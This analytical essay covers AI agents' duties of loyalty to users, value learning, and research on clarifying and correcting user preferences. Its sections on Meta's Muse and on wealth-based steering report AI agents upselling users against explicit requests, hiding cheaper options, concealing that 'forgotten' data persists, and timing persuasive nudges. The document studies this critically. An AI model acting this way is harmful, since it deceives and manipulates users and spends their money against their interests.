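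In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai argue that loyalty differs from what AI researchers usually call alignment, because the company that deploys the agent has interests too. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company has a deal with that seller. The purchase follows the instruction, and the user may never learn about the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

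Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, would place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. Software can't bear it, because it has no legal personhood and no assets to pay damages. Courts are also unlikely to impose it on the companies under existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent directly. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to legislate, with at least four obligations:

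- Disclose any commercial relationship, such as a referral fee, that could influence the agent's decisions.
- Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
- Use data collected during a task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
- Get her explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

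They argue that disclosure alone is not enough. A user who learns about a referral fee still can't see the options the agent passed over, and she may have allowed the agent to act without asking her first.

These duties differ from preference matching when two options suit the user equally well. For example, a traveller may be choosing between two nonstop flights to Chicago, one for $425 and one for $450 with extra legroom worth exactly $25 to her. An agent that matches her preferences perfectly may book either. If the second airline pays the developer $10 per booking, the developer can have the agent choose that airline whenever there is such a tie. Over 30 such trips, she spends $750 more and the developer earns $300, although no single booking goes against her preferences.

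Genasci Smith and colleagues would require the developer to disclose the fee, but their rule against steering might not forbid these bookings, since the legroom is worth its price to her. Traditional agency law is stricter. Riedl and Desai explain that human agents may not use their position to gain material benefits for themselves.

| What the assistant does | Under preference matching | Under a duty of loyalty |
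|---|---|---|
| Books a flight she likes less because the airline pays a fee | Wrong | Wrong |
| Lets a fee decide between flights she likes equally | Acceptable | The developer must at least disclose the fee |
| Books the right flight, then sells her travel dates to a hotel chain | Acceptable, unless it counts her preferences about data | Wrong without her informed consent, even if no harm follows |
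| Makes an honest mistake about which airport she prefers | Wrong | No breach of loyalty, though perhaps one of care |

Suppose the traveller who grew used to extra legroom had said in January that she was saving for a house. An agent that matched her current taste would buy the seats, but a good assistant would tell her what the upgrades had cost that year and let her decide.

The legal proposal wouldn't immediately help her, because Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist. They also expect private lawsuits to be too weak on their own, because a user can't see that her agent steered her and usually loses little each time. They therefore want developers to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator. A bill by Senator Mark Warner would bar agents from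 benefiting at the user's expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic set comparable standards for its Claude models in the constitution it published in January 2026. It asks Claude to look for the goal behind a request and for standards the user hasn't stated, while reading the request neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should treat that as a warning sign. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not turn it against the users it serves.

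The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also ask models to consider the intention behind a request and respect users' autonomy. They bar models from treating revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal in itself, a rule that comes close to a duty of loyalty.

These documents cover much of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask of a good assistant. But they mainly govern how the model behaves, and a company could follow them and still choose between versions of an assistant by how many users renew their subscriptions. The documents also give users no legal claim like the one a client has against a disloyal lawyer.

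### Muse as a test case

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that it can handle a user's email, book her travel, negotiate for her and pay with her card. It keeps working after she closes the app, and it makes suggestions she didn't ask for. A separate system lets it do low-risk tasks but pauses it to ask her before it does anything consequential, much as Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend for high-stakes actions.

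Meta promises that Muse contains no advertising and that users' conversations with it won't reach the company's advertising systems. Constantin points out that this is only a policy for now. Meta plans a confidential version later in the year, in which the company could not see what happens in a user's workspace.

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) draws on Muse's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser. Every hour, Muse updates pages on the user and on people who appear in her chats and emails, including people who have never used Muse. Meta designed it to infer goals she has not stated, and instructs it to strengthen its relationship with her. Muse also identifies which prompts work best on her; for example, the instructions include "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Agents share lessons with names removed, and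 these can include when nudges are most persuasive. According to Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), WIRED also reported the hourly updates and found that they cover personal history and ways to strengthen connections.

Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters to users so that it can help them, and that users decide how much access it gets and can tell it to forget things. Meta also said it removes identifying details before using lessons to improve the product. However, TIME found that Meta instructs Muse not to tell users that a "forgotten" fact may still be visible in the original message.

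None of these reports documents Muse steering a purchase for Meta's benefit. The instruction could produce a nudge after 10 p.m. that reminds the traveller to pack for Chicago, or one that reaches her when she is too tired to compare fares.

Meta's use of data is easier to judge. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require a company to get informed consent before using a user's interactions to train models or for its own commercial benefit. Constantin reports that Muse users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models, but this protects only those who find and use the setting. The instruction about forgotten facts is also hard to reconcile with loyalty, because it can leave a user believing she has erased something when she hasn't.

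Loyalty to the user does little for her friends. A page about a friend's disputes might even help Muse serve her better. The objection to such pages comes from the wider standard that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. Under that standard, an assistant also respects other people, and the people it affects have a say in its norms.

Critics focus on Meta's business model. In *Get An Agent Who Works For You*, Battelle (2026) argues that advertising is the foundation of Meta's profits and shapes its products, and that Muse lets the company collect information it could not get before. He expects Meta to add advertisements to Muse eventually, as it did to WhatsApp. This is a prediction, but Meta does have an incentive to add them.

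Meta could have a conflict of interest even without advertising. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* cites a report by the news outlet Sources that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he expects the company to take "a very small cut" of transactions. If the cut were 1% of the price, Meta would earn 25 cents more from the $450 flight than from the $425 one. A user would never notice this on one booking, but it could matter to Meta if it chose between versions of Muse based on the results of millions of bookings. A fixed fee per booking would remove the incentive to favour expensive flights, but Meta would still earn more by encouraging more trips.

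### Why loyalty still needs preferences

Much of this criticism does not rule out value learning. To act in a traveller's interests, an agent needs some view of what is good for her, and her preferences are usually the best evidence available. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* itself ties loyal action to consumers' explicit preferences as well as their interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a good assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, and they cite the work on assistance games in saying that the assistant should remain unsure about those preferences.

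Loyalty also doesn't determine how to fill a gap. Two assistants that earn no commission could book the Chicago traveller on different flights, one on the morning of the meeting and one the night before, and neither would be disloyal. Agency law fills gaps through implied authority, which Riedl and Desai describe as the authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. They imagine someone who must send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m., for up to $100. Choosing a $95 courier over the $75 postal service may be reasonable if there have been problems with the post. But the agent can choose well only by estimating how much the principal cares about reliability and about saving $20. The duty of care might require the agent to ask her, but it would still have to judge when the answer was worth the interruption.

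Letting values outweigh requests creates another difficulty, because the assistant has to infer the values too. If it wrongly concludes the traveller cares more about saving than about comfort, it may keep questioning purchases she is happy with. Leaving the final decision to her limits the harm, but she can still tire of defending her choices.

Loyalty has the advantage that an auditor can check part of it without knowing what the traveller prefers. The auditor could give the agent the same request many times, with the airline's fee in place for half the runs and removed for the rest. If the agent books that airline more often when the fee is in place, the fee is influencing its choices, whether or not the traveller would have liked the flight. This test detects only influences that the auditor can switch off. An agent trained on past bookings that fees had shaped might favour the same airline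 even with the fee removed.

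## Whether agents act on the user's request or on a profile of the user

Researchers can adapt the test of switching an airline's fee on and off to the user's own data. They can keep the request and the list of flights fixed, change what the agent can learn about the user's wealth, and see whether it recommends different flights.

### Identical requests from rich and poor users

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials of this kind in *Et Tu, Brute?*, on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the open-weight Qwen family. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differ in five traits: finances (rich or struggling), job (executive or hourly worker), health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each trait has two levels and every combination appears once, so the 16 rich users have the same mix of the other four traits as the 16 struggling ones.

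The agents chose from fixed lists of 200 options: flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance plans in Colorado ($85 to $1,350 a month) and doctoral programmes in computer science. The wording of each request did not indicate the user's income. The agent searched the list and recommended five options. It could also look up the user's traits or, in some versions, read her email, but it did not have to.

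The study's main measure is a price gap: the average price of the five recommended options for rich users, minus the same average for poor users. Everyone faced the same prices, so a gap can arise only from which options the agent picked. These are some of the gaps when agents could look up all five traits:

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
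| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended significantly more expensive options to rich users in every domain where they gave usable results. Larger models were no better, and within the GPT-5 family the price gap for flights rose with model size, from $13 for GPT-5-nano to $74 and then $107. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials but made little use of them, so an agent can have this information without basing its recommendations on it.

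Priyanshu and colleagues also compared the recommendations for both groups with those of an agent given no personal data. For flights, personal data raised the average recommended price by $85 for rich users and lowered it by $51 for poor users. For insurance, it raised the average by $172 for rich users and lowered it by $14 for poor users. They interpret the imbalance as upselling. It might partly arise because an agent without personal data may already recommend fairly cheap options, which leaves little room to go lower.

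They call the pattern "adversarial delegation", meaning that the personal data that make an agent useful also enable it to act against its user. The nearest comparison is surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to charge each buyer a different price. Here the seller's prices stay the same, but the buyer's own agent uses the data to steer different buyers to different options. The paper's formal definition is broader than the name suggests, because it covers any case in which rich users get more expensive recommendations on average, even if they are delighted with them. The agents upsold without being given a reason to, although a developer's conflict of interest can add one. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier finding that a sponsorship cue leads most models to recommend a flight costing about twice as much.

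### When the user asks for the cheapest flight

The gaps in the table average over four kinds of request. Users asked for a flight with no stated preference, the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight, or a flight under $200. The request for the cheapest flight is decisive because the user has said what she wants.

Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users who asked for the cheapest, and $128 to poor users who asked in the same words. That $208 gap is larger than the model's average gap across all four requests, so asking for the cheapest flight did not shrink it. For the same request, the gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus had the largest overall flight gap of the 13 models but mostly followed the request for the lowest price, so its steering must have happened mainly when users left the choice open.

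The $208 is the difference between the two groups, although the paper's discussion describes it as the excess over the cheapest fare. The cheapest flight cost $91, and even an agent that followed the request would average more than that because it had to name five flights. An agent might also list the cheapest flight first and then add some more comfortable alternatives for a user who could afford them. This could explain a $20 gap, since replacing one of the five flights with one that costs $100 more raises the average by $20. It can't explain Gemini's gap, because replacing one flight would raise the average by at most $158, even if the cheapest on the list were swapped for the most expensive.

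Priyanshu and colleagues also report that the agents' responses rarely mentioned weighing price against other factors, and usually offered the more expensive itinerary without revealing that a cheaper one existed. In the paper's opening example, an agent with no personal data is asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago and recommends the $91 economy ticket. After reading three emails about the user's finances, it recommends a $601 business-class seat.

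Giving a dollar limit worked better than asking for the "cheapest" flight. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap came close to zero for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can comfortably afford, whereas a dollar limit needs no interpretation. Part of the effect is mechanical, because flights under $200 can differ in price by at most $109. Still, the agents could have steered users within that range and mostly didn't.

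A spending limit constrains an agent only if it is low enough to rule something out. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models to pick ten restaurants from fixed lists of 100 real ones for 320 invented people. Customers spend more than twice as much per visit at the restaurants picked for the richest people as at those picked for the poorest. When the researchers gave everyone the same budget, which was high enough to exclude hardly anything, a gap of $13.30 per transaction remained. A traveller who doesn't want an agent to spend according to her income should therefore state the most she is willing to pay, which may be far less than she can afford.

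### Which data produced the gap

Priyanshu and colleagues also hid one trait at a time. Hiding the user's finances cut Opus's flight gap from $198 to $4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $177 to $17. Hiding any other trait left most of the gap in place or widened it. Hiding the user's job, for example, raised Opus's flight gap to $224 and GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month.

The first result follows almost entirely from the study's design, so it doesn't show that hiding financial data solves the problem. The rich and poor users had the same mix of jobs and neighbourhoods, so once their finances were hidden, the agent could not tell the two groups apart. In reality, an executive in an expensive neighbourhood is probably rich, and an agent could work that out without seeing her bank balance. If the agents started recommending more expensive flights to executives, the price gap between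 rich and poor users would not reveal it, because half of the study's executives were poor.

The email experiment is closer to how a personal assistant works. Each user had an inbox of ten emails, two for each trait, and the subject lines were the same for rich and poor users. The email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" listed capital gains of $847,000 for a rich user and wages of $31,400 for a poor one. The researchers varied how many emails the agent could open before it had to recommend flights.

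| Emails the agent could open | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$2 | −$1 | $1 |
| 2 | $248 | $175 | $68 |
| 4 | $122 | $129 | $53 |
| 6 | $111 | $112 | $37 |
| 8 | $67 | $83 | $17 |
| 10 | $59 | $91 | $23 |

The gap was largest when agents could open two emails and absent when they saw only subject lines. Reading order probably explains this. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it chose the two financial ones in 97% of trials, so it had only financial information about the user. An agent that opens all ten also gets information about her job, health and neighbourhood, which weakens the influence of the financial details.

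A simple calculation makes this plausible for Opus. If an agent opens the two financial emails first and weights every email equally, those two make up all of its evidence at a limit of two emails, half at four, and a fifth at ten. The gap should then fall from $248 to $124 and then to about $50, and it actually fell to $122 and $59. Gemini's gap fell much more slowly, so equal weighting is at best a rough account. Dilution might also explain why hiding the user's job widened the gap, since the agent then had one fewer fact to weigh against her finances.

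A privacy control that caps the number of emails can therefore backfire if the agent decides which ones to open. When all five traits were available, 11 of the 13 models looked up the user's finances in at least 93% of trials.

### Good service or steering?

There is a reasonable case for what most of these agents did. Richer people do, on average, buy better seats, and the extra money in the study paid for benefits such as direct flights, better cabins or insurance with lower deductibles. A human assistant who had worked for an executive for years would not book her a 5 a.m. flight with two stops to save $60. On the value-learning view, wealth is evidence about what a person wants, so an agent that ignored it would discard useful evidence. Such an agent might also recommend options that poor users can't afford.

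The argument against inferring preferences from wealth is that wealth is weak evidence of what any one person wants. Plenty of rich people fly economy on short trips. For insurance, the inference may even be backwards, because someone with large savings can more easily pay a high deductible and so has less need of the most comprehensive plan.

Value learning does not clearly support booking the better seat either. In the earlier example, an agent gave a 0.3 probability to the traveller caring about comfort, and asking her was worth 3.0. If the agent then learns that she is rich and raises the probability to 0.6, the comfortable flight becomes the better guess, with an expected value of 7.2 against 5.2 for the cheap one. But the value of asking also rises, to 4.0, so the agent has more reason to check with her than before, assuming she can answer reliably.

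Some personal data are much better evidence of a user's preferences than others. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 paid participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They later made 13 similar choices themselves. An agent with no information about them predicted 65% of these later choices, an agent given their written instructions predicted 71%, and an agent given their earlier choices predicted 74%. Two well-chosen earlier choices were enough for an agent to predict as well as it did with the instructions.

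This supports inferring what people want from what they have done, because many participants described their preferences poorly. But the useful data were a person's own choices in the same kind of decision. The flights a traveller has paid for herself are therefore a reasonable basis for choosing her next one, and a far better basis than her tax return. Models also differ in how much weight they give to a user's words. When a participant's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, agents given both followed the instructions 67% of the time when running on Claude Opus 4.5 and 49% of the time when running on GPT-5.4.

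The favourable reading fails when the agent contradicts an explicit request. Even "cheapest" leaves some room for judgement. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which she hadn't thought to rule out. A sensible agent might skip that flight. But poor travellers dislike long layovers too, and on a route as short as Denver to Chicago it is hard to see how such judgements could account for $208. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly failed its users here. It is unclear whether Opus failed the rich users who had not mentioned price, because those users were invented and nobody knows what they would have wanted.

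Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the price and type of the recommendations but not whether users were better off. Each trial was a single request with a neutral system prompt, so the results may not hold for an agent that has talked with someone for months or one whose developer has told it not to profile people. Using only two levels of wealth probably made the signal clearer than it would be in a real inbox. They also excluded five of the 39 combinations of model and domain because the models too often made up options or prices. They expect the effect elsewhere mainly because it appeared in four independently trained model families.

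They raise one objection that doesn't depend on welfare. If an agent uses an email about a user's pension to choose her flight, they consider this a breach of privacy even if she likes the flight, because the information was used outside the setting it belonged to. On the loyalty view, this is also a breach unless she consented. It is debatable how far connecting an inbox to an agent counts as consent, since many people connect one so that the agent will know them better.

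Comparing groups of users also can't reveal an agent that overspends for everybody. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), models chose between hotel rooms on a user's behalf. Their choices generally implied that the user would pay more for features such as a harbour view than real guests had in an earlier study. That study covered a single hotel in Hong Kong, so the comparison is loose.

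### Surface features and deeper values

An agent that relies on a user's wealth to decide what she wants mistakes something that often accompanies a preference for the preference itself. It can make the same mistake with her past choices. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An agent that has picked up the coincidence instead of her preference will recommend family doctors rather than any doctor who explains things well.

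That example comes from *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on such coincidences. A model first reads about a user who always makes the same kind of choice between two AI tools. For instance, she prefers a tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then has to predict her choice when the writing styles are swapped, so that the tool that avoids harm writes informally. If it picks that tool, it has followed the deeper value rather than the style.

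Nine models from 2024 and 2025 followed the deeper value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Giving the models 40 past choices to learn from was no better than giving them a handful.

That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the value and the style always go together in the test, so the user's record fits both explanations equally well however long it gets. No model could have worked out from the choices alone which explanation was right, which is a small instance of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The 30% is best read as a measure of how models break a tie, and they break it in favour of the surface feature. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a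 worst case, because features in real life seldom coincide perfectly.

It is also unclear how well people would infer a user's values from her record, as the models had to. Human volunteers predicted a user's choice 91% of the time, but they already knew which value she held. Models also did well at matching options to values when told which values were involved. The hard part is inferring reasons from choices, as with the traveller's late flights home.

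### The cost of sticking to the words

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) shows why ignoring the profile and doing exactly what the user typed would be a poor remedy for these errors, even though it would avoid all of them. Each of the paper's 205 scenarios, set on a simulated iPhone, combines a simple request with a requirement that the user has not stated but that the agent could discover by looking around the phone. The requirements fall into four groups: goals implied by the situation, irreversible harm, privacy, and accessibility.

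In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings to free up space. Four recordings are past the 90-day retention limit, but two of them are attached to unfinished tasks. Some leading models deleted all four. In another scenario, a student asks the agent to email a lab report, and two of the three files it might send contain research participants' names and birth dates.

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 later led the leaderboard, Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026), with 53.2%, while its successor, Opus 4.7, reached 45.9%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. An agent also had to meet every criterion to pass, and it could not ask the user anything. GPT-5.2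 Pro met 73% of the individual criteria.

Agents often failed by acting without checking the calendar, the file's status or the device that was playing the sound. In scenarios where a phone was sending audio or video to another device, eight models changed settings in 73% of their attempts without finding out where the content was playing. The agents in the wealth study had the opposite fault, since they nearly always looked up the user's finances for a task that didn't call for it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it suggests that agents should use information that bears directly on the request, rather than always using the profile or always ignoring it. For example, an unfinished task attached to a recording bears directly on whether the user wants it deleted, while her income bears on her choice of flight only through a guess about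 what people like her tend to buy.

### What a test with real travellers would need

Of these studies, Ellis and Huang's experiment comes closest to the test needed to answer the wealth question. The participants were real people, the agents' choices could determine a cash bonus, and participants later made their own choices without knowing that the researchers would judge the agents' choices against them. But the choices were between lotteries, and nobody asked participants afterwards whether they were happy with the agent's picks.

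A study of flights could recruit travellers with a range of incomes who are about to pay for real trips. For each trip, the researchers would randomly choose whether the agent saw only the request, the request and the traveller's past bookings, or the request and her whole inbox. On some trips, she would choose from the full list of flights herself before seeing any recommendation. The researchers would record what she bought and whether she changed or cancelled it. A few weeks after the trip, they would show her the flights the agent had not recommended, with their prices, and ask which one she would have wanted.

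If rich travellers who see the full list of flights choose the same expensive ones that an agent with access to their inbox chooses for them, and still prefer them weeks later, then most of the gap is good service. If they choose cheaper flights, the agent has been spending their money based on a stereotype. Satisfaction ratings alone could not distinguish these cases, because a traveller who never sees the $91 ticket may be content with the $601 seat.

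## Whether asking and showing assumptions solves the problem

An agent that infers a rich traveller would probably enjoy business class can ask her before it books, or show her what it has assumed and let her correct it. Either step would probably have stopped the agent that recommended a $601 seat to someone who wanted the cheapest fare. Researchers have tested both remedies, but mostly on tasks where the user has a fixed goal, which is the easiest case for both.

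### Training an assistant to ask better questions

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small language model to ask more useful questions. One of the researchers is Pattie Maes, whose mail agent of the 1990s learned by watching its user. They worked on image generation, where requests leave out a great deal and detailed descriptions of photographs can stand in for complete requests. The training has four steps:

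1. A language model splits the full description of a photograph into separate details, such as the colour of a car, and writes a yes-or-no check for each.
2. The software hides between 1 and 15 of the details, favouring important ones, and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
3. The assistant sees only that request. It questions a simulated user, a language model that has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
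4. The assistant writes its best guess at the full description, and another model checks which hidden details the guess contains.

The reward is the share of the missing utility that the assistant recovers:

recovered utility = total weight of the hidden details recovered ÷ total weight of all the hidden details

Suppose a traveller asks for a flight without mentioning that they must land by noon (weighted 0.9 for importance) and like a window seat (weighted 0.3). An assistant that finds out only about the arrival time scores 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 0.75. In training, however, Pranav M R and colleagues gave every detail the same weight, so finding out only about the seat would have scored just as high. This fits poorly with the aim of asking about what matters most, although weighted and unweighted scores ranked their assistants in the same order.

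The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced those that recovered more details than average. A detail that the assistant could guess without asking would appear in most attempts, so recovering it did little to raise an attempt above the average. This training approximates the value-of-asking calculation without anyone having to specify the probabilities.

Some simulated users answered every question, while others lost patience. With a budget of *B* questions, the probability that an impatient user answered at most *b* of them was (*b*/*B*)^1.5. With a budget of ten, for example, she had a 35% chance of answering five or fewer.

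On 78 new requests, with a patient user and one question per hidden detail, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the details and the untrained model recovered 27.7%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 13.6% and 14.8% respectively, so training had improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses. With impatient users, the trained assistant recovered 69.1%. A version trained on impatient users, which could have learned to ask its most valuable questions first, recovered 65.9%. When trained assistants could choose when to stop asking, they mostly stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

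The researchers then tested both versions of the assistant on people and analysed results from 76 of them. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Everyone did this three times with each version.

| Average per image | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
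| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The similarity score compares the generated image with the photograph, and identical images score 1. Both gains are small, but the trained assistant's was nearly twice as large, and people reached it with fewer answers and in less time. But they read and wrote 37% more words, because the questions and answers were longer. Some of the time saved may have been waiting time, since the trained model generated less than half as much text per image, including its hidden reasoning. The study didn't measure how tiring people found either version.

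The result is encouraging for requests like "nothing before eight", where the user knows the answer but left it out. It is less informative about whether an assistant can judge when to interrupt, because in the human study the assistant asked a question at every turn and the person decided when to stop. Participants could also check every answer against the photograph, which they could see throughout, whereas a traveller has no such reference for the right flight.

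### Preferences that direct questions miss

*ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on preferences that behave in different ways during a conversation. It has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios, each with a simulated user. Its four kinds of "preference dynamics" can all occur in one request for a flight to New York:

- **Hard underspecification.** The user has a firm preference, such as her travel date, and reveals it only if the agent asks.
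- **Soft underspecification.** She would like something, such as a flight without a layover, but could do without it. An agent that fails to provide it still gets partial credit.
- **Unachievable preference.** She wants something that doesn't exist, such as a fare within a budget that is too low for any flight. The agent has to discover this, tell her, and agree on a fallback.
- **Triggered preference.** She has no preference until the agent brings up a feature. On seeing a fare that includes checked luggage, she realises she needs it.

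*ACCORD* assumes that direct questions can't uncover triggered preferences. Its simulated user deflects general questions such as "anything else?" and responds only when the agent raises the specific feature. An agent could presumably ask about that feature, but it would have to know which one to name. CoPref makes the same argument against questioning non-experts.

The table gives the average score for each kind of preference in completed tasks, where 1 means the agent fully satisfied the preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of the five models overall.

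| Preference | Shopping: Claude | Shopping: all five | Travel: Claude | Travel: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | 0.80 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.88 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Soft underspecification | 0.93 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61–0.82 | 0.61 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.09–0.23 | 0.65 | 0.38–0.66 |

Partial credit inflates the soft scores. If a miss still earned 0.5 on average, Claude's 0.93 would mean it satisfied about 86% of these preferences, similar to its score for the hard ones in travel.

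In shopping, the models did far worse on triggered preferences than on anything else. In travel, three of the five models did slightly or clearly worse on unachievable preferences, so the scores don't support *ACCORD*'s claim that triggered preferences were the hardest kind for every model in both domains. The travel scores for triggered preferences may also be inflated. An agent chose from about 14 options for each booking, and the one correct option always satisfied the triggered preference, so an agent could pick it for other reasons without ever mentioning the feature. This was much less likely in shopping, where the catalogue had 1.2 million products.

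Even Claude satisfied every preference in only 26% of shopping scenarios and 21% of travel scenarios. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so current agents may well score higher.

To get agents to think about what they don't know, *ACCORD* made them declare before every step whether they had an uncertainty to raise with the user. Claude went from 4.5 to 7.5 messages per completed travel task, but its overall score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816. Two weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns. DeepSeek-V3.2's completion rate on travel tasks fell from 100% to 57%, and Llama 3.1's fell from 96% to 23%.

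Training a model to help people discover what they want may work better than instructing it to. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trained such a model, then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with it or with one of two untrained versions. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the plain version and 72% for the version given instructions. They also finished sooner. But the margin over the plain version is small, and writers may have given high ratings even if they settled for the model's ideas instead of discovering their own.

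### Letting the user correct the agent's assumptions

Asking requires the user to do work before the agent acts. The agent can instead guess her preferences and let her edit the guesses. For the Chicago trip, it might display "nonstop, economy, carry-on only, arrive two hours early, up to $400" with an edit button beside each item. Showing the guesses also lets her see assumptions that the agent was too confident to ask about. If the list included "happy to pay more, based on your tax filing", she could delete that line.

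Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that works along these lines. Before it starts, PISTA infers what the user intends and lists decisions she may want to make herself, such as how to treat missing values. She can add, remove, reorder or rewrite them. PISTA then works in steps and pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause it explains what it did, shows the formula, and lets her edit only that step. If her edit affects later steps, PISTA creates a new branch and keeps the old one for comparison.

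Sabouri and colleagues based the design on sessions in which eight people used a simpler prototype. Three of them had trouble stating their constraints at the start, and all eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what they should check. The researchers then had 16 people do one 15-minute task with PISTA and another with the same agent without these features. Each task had five requirements.

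Users understood the work better with PISTA. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.4 relevant points, against 2.9 with the plain agent. They also felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 reported a stronger sense of ownership of the result. But they met about the same share of the requirements with PISTA (53%) as with the plain agent (50%). They noticed slightly more problems with PISTA (2.1 per session against 1.8), but this did little to improve the finished spreadsheets.

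The study tested all the features together, so it is hard to say how much the list of decisions contributed. Only nine participants used the list. Several people said it helped them notice discrepancies they would otherwise have missed, so it may be valuable to those who read it. Most participants were graduate students and most used language models often, so a less experienced group might use the list even less.

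Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, goes further by proposing a panel of choices beside the text box. His mock-up for ChatGPT has check boxes for the goal, style, tone and format of a piece of writing. He argues that people recognise an option more easily than they recall it, and points to airline and hotel websites as proof that such panels work. The software could still set defaults and recommend options. The paper reports no user study. *Intent Tagging* (2025) studied a related idea with users. In a lab study, twelve employees of a large software company made slides using editable tags that described what they wanted, and the researchers compared this with chatting and with choosing from a gallery. The researchers examined how people worked with tags and what benefits and difficulties they perceived, so the study was not designed to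 show whether tags capture preferences more accurately.

A panel also lets users state only the preferences its designer expected. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), 31 people tried two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on tasks that included planning a three-day holiday. Many wanted to choose their own flights because their criteria depended on each other. For example, the number of stops a traveller will accept may depend on the time of day and on whether she earns frequent-flyer miles, which is hard to express with check boxes.

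### Why a correction may not last

Suppose the traveller moves her 6 a.m. flight to 10 a.m. This corrects the booking, but the agent may keep its assumption that she accepts early departures to save money, and book another early flight next month. To prevent this, she has to be able to correct the assumption, and the agent has to save the correction.

In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and classified each system by six properties of the intent it acts on: how specific it is, what it leaves open, how firmly the user holds it, how directly the user expressed it, who shaped it, and how long the system retains it. Many systems stored what users wanted and some inferred it from behaviour, but few combined such inferences with a lasting record that users could inspect and revise. Almost none distinguished a passing idea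 from a firm decision, so "maybe somewhere warm?" could carry the same weight as "I have to be there by noon".

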